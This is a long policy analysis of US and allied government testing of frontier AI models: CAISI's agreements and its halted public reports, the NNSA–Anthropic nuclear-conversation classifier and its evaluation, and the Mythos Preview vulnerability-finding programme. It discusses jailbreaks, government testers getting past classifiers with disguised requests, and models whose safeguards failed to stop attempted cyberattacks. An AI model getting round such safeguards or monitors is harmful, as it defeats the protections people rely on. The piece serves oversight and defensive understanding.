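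NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the main terms. CAISI can test models before and after public release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, as they do for AISI. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, so government experts can use secret knowledge of weapons or enemy methods without revealing it to the company. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from across government.

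By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, so some federal officials had first-hand knowledge of systems the public had not seen. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI.

The 2024 announcement was about safety research and gave AISI a role in advising the developers. In the second, NIST emphasised national security and "the state of international AI competition" instead, and did not mention Britain, although the US and British institutes kept working together.

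Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the agreements. NIST did not give a minimum length for a test, say which models a developer must submit, or name the models in its 40 evaluations. Most importantly for a developer, it did not explain what happens after a bad result. CAISI may be able to ask for a delay, or it may only be able to pass on its findings and leave others to decide whether to act. The announcement presents the testing as a source of "voluntary product improvements", which suggests the latter. But a developer could not have learned from it what sort of result would bring a call from the White House, or how much notice it would get.

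Commerce soon removed the announcement from its website, Rozen reported for Reuters on May 11. The link produced an error message and later led to CAISI's general site. Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately explained why. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, was still asking Lutnick for the reason in a letter about the centre's troubles (Khanna, 2026).

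Other officials wanted the testing to be led from outside CAISI. The day before CAISI's announcement, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a three-way struggle between Commerce, the intelligence agencies and officials who favoured the industry. Companies that signed with CAISI in May could not be sure it would still have an important role by the autumn.

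### The halt to public reports

On June 9, 2026, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government carried out its June 2 executive order, which gave classified cyber testing to other agencies. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI would continue to test models and share its results inside government.

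The sources linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The White House did not confirm this. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Some officials gave the paper a less flattering account, saying the executive order handed a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. Both accounts could be true, because a real concern about security can also help one side in a dispute over who does the work.

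There is a reasonable case for secrecy. Criminals can use published scores to choose which model to jailbreak, and a careful description of how safeguards failed may help someone repeat the attack. Foreign governments can learn from public reports how well the United States tests models and which dangers it has not yet thought to look for. Under the June order, a classified test determines which models get special treatment, and detailed public scores could help outsiders guess the threshold.

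But the institutes had already found ways to publish without revealing many sensitive details. In 2024 AISI withheld its biology results and published the rest, and the joint technical report on Sonnet referred to one of the jailbreaks only as "Known Attack #1". In 2025 the companies described flaws after fixing them. Security is a good reason to leave out methods and to delay publication until a flaw is fixed, but a much weaker reason to stop publishing altogether.

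The pause had exceptions, and they make the security argument look odd. CAISI published an assessment, completed on July 8, of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release, and that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month, CAISI and AISI jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, whose weights were due for release by July 27. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

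A hacker would probably find that more useful than a report on an American model, whose developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. The government may have had commercial and diplomatic reasons to treat the two differently. Reports on Chinese models can steer American businesses away from them, and CAISI has no private agreement with Moonshot to protect. Neither reason concerns the attacks and weapons that the Journal's sources had spoken of.

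Even the reports on Chinese models began to cover less. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study the subject and publish "as appropriate".

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made a broader case for publication in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers test models better. He gave the example of CAISI's work on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd did not object to a larger role for the NSA, but he wanted it to work with CAISI, which would publish what it could.

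Some public knowledge now comes from benchmarks that companies develop with CAISI. In October Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, published one called DualChem, on a subject the government chose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on chemistry that could serve either good or harmful ends, which Scale put to about 30 frontier models. The models answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models often recognised that a question was potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These findings are useful, and they were published without giving anyone dangerous instructions. But Scale is a contractor that sells tests, and a benchmark of 30 models does not replace a government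 report on a model that a developer is about to release.

The missing reports also make sudden government action harder for outsiders to assess. If CAISI had regularly published how hard it was to jailbreak each leading model, members of Congress and rival developers could have judged whether a newly reported jailbreak was unusual. Since June, people outside government have mostly had to rely on the developer's statements or on leaks.

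### Money, leadership and influence

CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News that called the center "tiny" (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Running a test can be cheap, but building one as hard as AISI's Zero Energy range takes months of specialists' time. CAISI also has to watch five American developers, several Chinese ones and whatever other agencies ask about, and some of its staff have left.

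CAISI's leadership has been even less stable than its finances. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, four days after he took over as director. Khanna wrote that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced Burns and had been in the post for about three months when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his resignation on July 20. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only three weeks earlier, took on the job as well. In November CAISI, by then called CAISSI, still had no permanent head.

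This matters because someone has to explain test results to senior officials, for example by telling a cabinet secretary that a model's score has jumped, or that an alarming-sounding jailbreak is the fourth of its kind this year. An established director whose calls get returned can do that, but an acting director who also runs NIST has less time for it. AISI is better placed, since at least one person who knows its test results has a reason to attend when ministers discuss them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

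CAISI can reach other officials, for example through the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings in experts from other agencies, some of whom will have watched the tests themselves. But most of these experts are specialists several levels below the people who can order a developer to withdraw a model. CAISI reviewed Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026, but officials still issued the order against it that month.

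The recent request that CAISI report informally to a White House office could shorten that route. Supporters told the Associated Press that it might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials would soften or bury findings awkward for the industry. For developers, the greater danger is that a preliminary result might reach the White House before CAISI has checked it or told the company. The arrangement would be safer if testers had to attach the conditions of each test, and had to give the developer a chance to respond unless the danger was too urgent to wait, but no such rule is public.

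Congress could make the centre harder to bypass. On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for a stronger CAISI, with the federal government leading the testing of the most advanced systems. OpenAI has an interest in this, since one federal tester would suit it better than a different regime in every state. A statute could protect the centre's budget and its right to publish. Although it could not make a president's advisers read the centre's reports, it could require them to get CAISI's written assessment before they act against a model.

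## The nuclear safeguards project: when the government holds the secret

CAISI tests models for several kinds of danger and leaves the developer to fix the problems it finds. For nuclear weapons, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) also helped build a safeguard. The NNSA, part of the Energy Department, maintains the US nuclear stockpile and tries to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. It began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. On August 21, 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had jointly developed a classifier to identify conversations in which someone may be seeking help with a nuclear weapon.

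### What each side could not see

To find out whether its model gives dangerous answers, a developer needs someone who can recognise them. For biology, Anthropic could bring in experts, and before releasing its Claude 4 models it had biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte question the models over three days. But much of the important knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so Anthropic's staff could not reliably tell a textbook fact from a government secret.

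The law makes it risky for a company to test by itself whether its model can reveal nuclear weapons secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the US government can classify private citizens' work even if they had no access to classified information. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public sources. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute. A company that tested its own model thoroughly might end up with material it was not allowed to keep.

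Anthropic therefore left the testing to the NNSA. In the system card for Claude 4 (the safety document published with the model), the company wrote that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and that the agency gave it "only high-level metrics and guidance".

The NNSA knew which details would help someone build a nuclear weapon, but it could not see how people used Claude. Anthropic had the conversations and a duty to protect its users' data. Without Anthropic, the agency might have written a filter that blocked ordinary engineering coursework, and Anthropic would have had to guess what to block if it had worked alone.

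### How they built the filter

The project started with red-teaming. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA staff had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet this way since April 2024 in a top secret computing environment, and that a pilot programme running to February 2025 would cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before. It did not publish the findings. Claude 3 Sonnet was already on sale to the public when the tests began.

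After about a year of this, the two sides began work on a safeguard. Anthropic describes the process in roughly these steps:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, meaning signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could check conversations as they happened.
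3. Using example prompts from the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked the results against the correct labels and sent back comments. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

The list made this possible because it described what a suspicious request looks like without revealing the secret behind it. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had generated artificial prompts, instead of taking them from real conversations, to protect users' privacy (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic found these limits on sharing information harder to deal with than the engineering.

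### The test results

The test used more than 300 artificial prompts, and the classifier labelled 96.2 percent of them correctly. It flagged none of the harmless prompts and caught 94.8 percent of those about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first described the remaining 5.2 percent as harmless conversations wrongly flagged. Axios later corrected the story, because these were harmful prompts the classifier had missed.

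These percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful, and the classifier missed about 11 of those. The other 80 or so were harmless, which is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would still flag none of 80 about 45 percent of the time.

An error rate of 1 percent would matter a good deal in real use because dangerous requests are rare. If people held 100,000 harmless conversations on nuclear subjects and 10 dangerous ones, the classifier would probably catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones, but it would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A person or another system would then have to sort through all the flagged conversations.

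The test was also partly circular, because Anthropic built the classifier from the NNSA's indicators and generated the test prompts from the NNSA's examples. A good score shows that the classifier follows the agency's description of a suspicious request. It is weaker evidence that the classifier would catch a determined person who disguises the request, which is how government testers got past some of Anthropic's other classifiers. Anthropic did not report a separate score for disguised prompts.

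### What happened on real traffic

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experiment. Real conversations were messier than the artificial ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with hierarchical summarisation, a further step that examines several flagged conversations together. The added context showed that the conversations were harmless.

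The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red team, which was doing routine testing and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test in one respect, because the red team had not written its prompts with this classifier in mind. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts the team had tried, and it published no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic. A true detection rate would be hard to calculate anyway, because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations went unflagged.

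The original problem partly remained, because Anthropic decided which flagged conversations were harmless. This is easy when people are discussing the news, but much harder with a borderline technical exchange, because the staff still can't recognise the secret. Anthropic's account mentions no procedure for sending such a conversation to the NNSA, and doing so would raise the privacy problem again. If the indicator list left out a dangerous topic, Anthropic would not know that the topic was dangerous, and the NNSA would not see anyone asking about it.

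### Was the danger overstated?

A sceptic could argue that the project guarded against a minor danger. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, held workshops on nuclear security with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum's resulting paper, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), concludes that an attacker's main obstacle is obtaining high-quality nuclear material, not knowledge. And if Phillips could produce a bomb design as a student in 1976, a chatbot that helps with the design may not add much to the danger.

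Anthropic seems to have lowered its estimate of the danger. On February 24, 2026, six months after announcing the classifier, it published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version drops radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

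The scarcity of nuclear material is a good reason to worry more about biology, but a classifier that runs alongside others is a modest precaution against a very large harm. The Forum's workshops covered theft from and sabotage of civilian nuclear sites, and deliberately avoided weapons development because the subject requires classified information. Their conclusion therefore does not settle how much a model could help someone who already had the material. The best evidence on that is the output the NNSA's testers obtained from Claude, which remains secret. The agency did think the problem worth more than a year of its staff's time, although its responsibility for nuclear dangers may make it more inclined to see them.

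### Privileged access

Another worry is that such safety work gives a company access to government that its rivals lack. Six days after announcing the classifier, Anthropic (2025) introduced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council of former senators and senior officials. Its members have included two former heads of the NNSA, one of them Jill Hruby (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, *Jill Hruby*). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as an attempt to secure a place in a lucrative market. The Energy Department's laboratories, which had helped to develop the classifier, were also customers. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 employees.

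None of this shows that the NNSA went easy on Claude. Anthropic also offered to share its method through the Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the agency, which suggests it did not want to keep the relationship to itself. But officials who spend a year with one company's model will know that model best when they buy one. The agency could reduce Anthropic's advantage by offering every developer the same testing and indicator list, but there is no public sign that it has.

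Any influence Anthropic had gained did not protect it in its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. The General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, removed Anthropic from its main list of approved suppliers. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

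The dispute was about how the military could use Claude and did not involve the classifier. Two years of cooperation with nuclear specialists did not visibly help Anthropic with the president or the defence secretary, and this dispute in another department led to a review of the cooperation itself.

### What has become of the project

Relations with the government later improved. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists an October 8, 2026 pledge of $150 million to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, and an October 27 expansion of its agreement with GSA. It is not publicly known how the Energy Department's review ended, or whether the NNSA is still testing Claude and updating the indicators. Updates matter because the NNSA developed the indicators while testing models that are now several generations old.

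The classifier may still be running. When Anthropic described the new safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it listed classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on frontier AI development. It did not list one for nuclear weapons, but the new safeguards were added to a standard set that could include the older classifier.

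No other developer is publicly known to have adopted the method. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes the Forum's nuclear programme, which releases material only after careful expert review because publishing on the subject could itself be dangerous. Some members may therefore have built a filter without announcing it, though the Forum's January 2026 paper suggests otherwise. It mentions classifiers only as one possible safeguard and still describes secrecy as a significant barrier for developers, five months after Anthropic had offered them a way around it. For future work, it proposes tests that need no classified information. These would be easier for companies without a government partner but could not draw on what the NNSA knows.

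### Why it worked

The hazard was narrow, the government had long since decided which nuclear knowledge to protect, and its specialists could list the warning signs. This approach is limited even within the nuclear field. When the danger is theft or sabotage, the Forum's experts found it hard to identify knowledge that is harmful in itself, since an attacker would mostly need to get past guards, locks and computer security. The warning signs of a cyberattack are even harder to list, because a company testing its own network may ask a model the same questions as an attacker.

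The NNSA also had both the expertise and the ability to write a version of it that the company could read, so it did not have to agree on the indicators with several other departments. CAISI, by contrast, has to borrow much of its specialist knowledge from other agencies.

Finally, the two sides had time to find out what each was allowed to share, and then to correct the classifier over several rounds. About 16 months passed between the first tests and the announcement, and no product launch is known to have depended on the result.

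Because the project was not under pressure, we can also learn less from it about sudden government action. The NNSA is not known to have asked Anthropic to delay or withdraw a model, so there is no warning time to measure and no known order that needed written grounds. An official who found a serious nuclear danger in a model already on sale would have had less time to act than the 16 months it took to write the list.

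## Claude Mythos Preview: warning governments, banks and infrastructure firms, April 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic knew things that the government could not find out for itself, the reverse of the nuclear project. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On April 7 it announced that it did not plan to release the model to the public. It would instead give selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before other developers built something similar.

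Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the software flaws the model had found. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic wrote that the model had found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

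### Who heard before the announcement

By March 29, nine days before the announcement, Anthropic was privately telling top US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The date of the first briefing is not public, so some officials may have known for longer. Around this time, Anthropic briefed agencies including CISA, which helps defend civilian networks and infrastructure, and NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), which does not give the exact dates.

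Part of the news was out before most officials had heard it from Anthropic. Fortune had obtained an unpublished blog post in which the company described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities.

Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with technology executives about a week before the Mythos announcement. They asked how secure AI models were and how to respond to cyberattacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was on the call, along with the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and two security companies.

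Officials had reason to distrust Anthropic. The Pentagon had recently labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was suing over it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and an influential critic of the company, said on a podcast that whenever Anthropic scared people, one had to ask whether it was a tactic. But he thought its warning about cyberattacks was "more on the real side" (Fortune, 2026). He reasoned, without relying on Anthropic's word, that a model that gets better at writing code will also get better at finding mistakes in it.

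It is unclear whether any US agency could use the model before April 7. Axios reported on April 19 that the National Security Agency was using it, even though the NSA belongs to the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. CAISI was reportedly testing it by April 21. Many of the private companies had been using it for several weeks before Anthropic announced it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the repair effort Project Glasswing. It named 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

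The partners could use the model to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and attack their own systems as an intruder would. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Partners agreed to share lessons with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

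Anthropic published the report early, on May 22, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The partners had not published most of the details because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

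Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. When the model finds a possible flaw, Anthropic's staff or one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it and judge how serious it is. If the flaw is real and nobody has fixed it, the reviewers write a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic normally publishes the details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. Until then it publishes only a cryptographic hash of each finding, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders check later that the details have not changed.

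Repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's published counts in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on November 2.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
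| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November figures include flaws that other Claude models found. They probably leave out some repairs, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. But the gap is mainly due to a shortage of people. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Many were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports from elsewhere.

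Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's records in September and found discrepancies. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed 202. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells rival information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat the comparison from the public ledger. In May, outside reviewers had checked some of the flaws that the model rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for only 62 percent of them. Anthropic therefore exaggerated the severity of its early findings, but even half of the 6,202 serious flaws that the model reported in open-source software would be more than 3,000.

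### Why the Treasury took charge

The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, led the administration's response at first, but Bessent soon took over much of it. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces Bessent's interest to warnings from banks that advanced models could endanger the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Banks use one of these systems, Fedwire, to send each other money instantly. It carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all of that if it failed. A successful attack on Fedwire could therefore stop payments even at banks whose own defences had held.

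*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) cites officials who said Bessent also thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect the financial system and other infrastructure. Cairncross came to believe that the Treasury had become too involved. Bessent had an advantage in this dispute because banks and infrastructure companies trusted him, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive to his concerns about finance.

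On April 7, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television.

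The officials also encouraged the banks to use Mythos to look for flaws, Cyber Daily reported, citing Bloomberg. JPMorganChase was already a Glasswing partner, and several of the other banks reportedly got access that month. The number of flaws they found is not public. Anthropic described only one banking result in its May update, a fraud case in which the model helped an unnamed bank stop a $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account.

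The Treasury asked for the model too. On April 17, Bessent and Wiles met Amodei at the White House. Axios reported that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the discussion.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), thought this response was far too weak. She wrote to Bessent on June 3 that he and the banking regulators had "merely convened a meeting" and requested access while they continued to loosen bank supervision. Regulators had proposed a rule that would let examiners act on a cyber weakness only if it was likely to cause a bank material harm, not if it simply could. Warren pointed out that this is hard to show for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet. Her letter is partisan, and the proposal dated from October 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. But she was right that officials who had urgently warned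 banks about undiscovered flaws were also making it harder for examiners to act on them.

### The warning in Britain

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, seems to have learned of the danger from the news. He said in New York on April 14 that "last Friday" one woke up to find that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026)). That Friday was three days after American bank chiefs met at the Treasury. Bailey may have been speaking loosely. But AISI, another part of the British state, tested the model that month, so either its knowledge did not reach the central bank quickly or Bailey chose not to mention it.

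British regulators then used their existing channels. Raconteur described plans for an urgent meeting of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which the Bank of England and financial firms prepare together for disruption. On May 15 the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, issued a joint statement telling firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, fix more flaws and fix them faster, check their suppliers and open-source software, and prepare to recover from an attack. They added that none of this was a new requirement.

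Without access to Mythos, a bank that follows this advice still can't find out what the model would discover in its systems. On May 29 Bailey said that British banks had not yet obtained it. He said Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, but the matter was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". Milliken's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* also notes that some security experts considered fears of unlimited hacking overstated. Within days The Next Web reported that British financial institutions had recently gained access, so the obstacle may have cleared soon after Bailey spoke.

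Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief the board's members on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). He argued that no country could protect its banks alone because they are so closely connected to banks elsewhere.

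### Who had to wait

Banks, power companies and water utilities look to CISA for advice on cyber threats. Anthropic had briefed the agency, but Axios reported on April 21 that it did not have the model. CISA got full access only around the start of June. Even then, the White House cyber office had not explained how CISA should use the model, a US official told Defense One (2026). The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce under the Trump administration, but it is unclear whether this explains the delay.

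Other federal agencies also lacked guidance, and Anthropic partly filled the gap. It briefed the agencies' technology chiefs in early May (Defense One (2026)), and its executives briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). The government's technology staff were therefore learning about a national security problem from a company that relied on its own evidence.

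State officials had even less information. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), repeated an account by Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, of how Anthropic described the model. Yet local authorities run much of the infrastructure that attackers might target, which was one of Vance's main worries, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Jerusalem Post.

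Power, water and health care were also poorly represented among the first partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, announced about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in these sectors. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The estimate suggests these organisations needed the model in April as much as the technology companies did.

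The US government was one reason for the delay. In spring it reportedly asked Anthropic to pause the expansion of access (TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*). The Wall Street Journal linked the government's opposition to a shortage of computing power, but Anthropic told Axios that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing new partners with the government (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). Security may have been another concern, since Bloomberg had reported that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos through an outside vendor. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) describes growing unease in the national security agencies as the list of companies lengthened.

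No written request or statement of reasons is public. But Anthropic did not announce a large expansion of access until June, and said it followed weeks of work with the government and others. Officials had therefore gained some influence over who could use a private company's model without a law or an order, and a foreign bank waiting for access had no decision to read or challenge.

### Europe's long wait

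The European Commission began talks with Anthropic shortly after the announcement, but did not get access after four or five meetings. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission's AI Office had not obtained Mythos, while OpenAI had given the Commission access to its own new model. At the end of May, Commission officials flew to San Francisco to ask for access in person (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)).

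That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems if EU bodies ran the model on them, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. This concern is reasonable, because a model that searches a government network for weaknesses produces a list of them that would be useful to spies.

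The talks took most of the summer, and the US order that forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June probably slowed them. On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5, one of the withdrawn models. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that ENISA did not have the newer version, 5.1. ENISA also had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). On October 6 Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move to a new access programme that includes Mythos 5.1. ENISA may have received that version since then, but no one has publicly confirmed it.

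The Brussels research institute CEPS (2026) objected that an EU agency had spent weeks asking a private American company to let it see a threat to Europe's infrastructure. CEPS wanted the AI Office to be able to test models' offensive cyber abilities itself. The office would then depend less on what developers say about their models, but it would still need a copy of each model to test.

### Did the warning buy time?

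Anthropic argues that its approach let defenders start work before attackers had similar tools. Without the warning, most companies might have first learned of the danger from a rival's release. Large software companies, which control their own code and can send fixes to users quickly, made good use of the time. Mozilla sent out fixes quickly, and one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

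The head start was short. Anthropic said on June 2 that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but AISI had already reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's simulated company network. By then maintainers were known to have patched only 97 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Organisations outside the first group of partners, including most power and water companies, had little more than a public announcement to act on.

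The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. The company did have something to gain, since warning that a product is uniquely powerful also advertises it.

Schneier's objection is more convincing about secrecy than about the model's ability. Anthropic acknowledged that publicly available models could find many flaws, but Mythos Preview was the first to complete AISI's simulated attack. The NSA and CAISI could also examine the model, but most other officials could not. The Treasury warned banks about the model on April 7 without having access to it, and in June Warren was still quoting Anthropic's claims from newspaper reports. AISI's published results were the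 main public check on those claims, and the American testers published nothing comparable.

### From the warning to the June order

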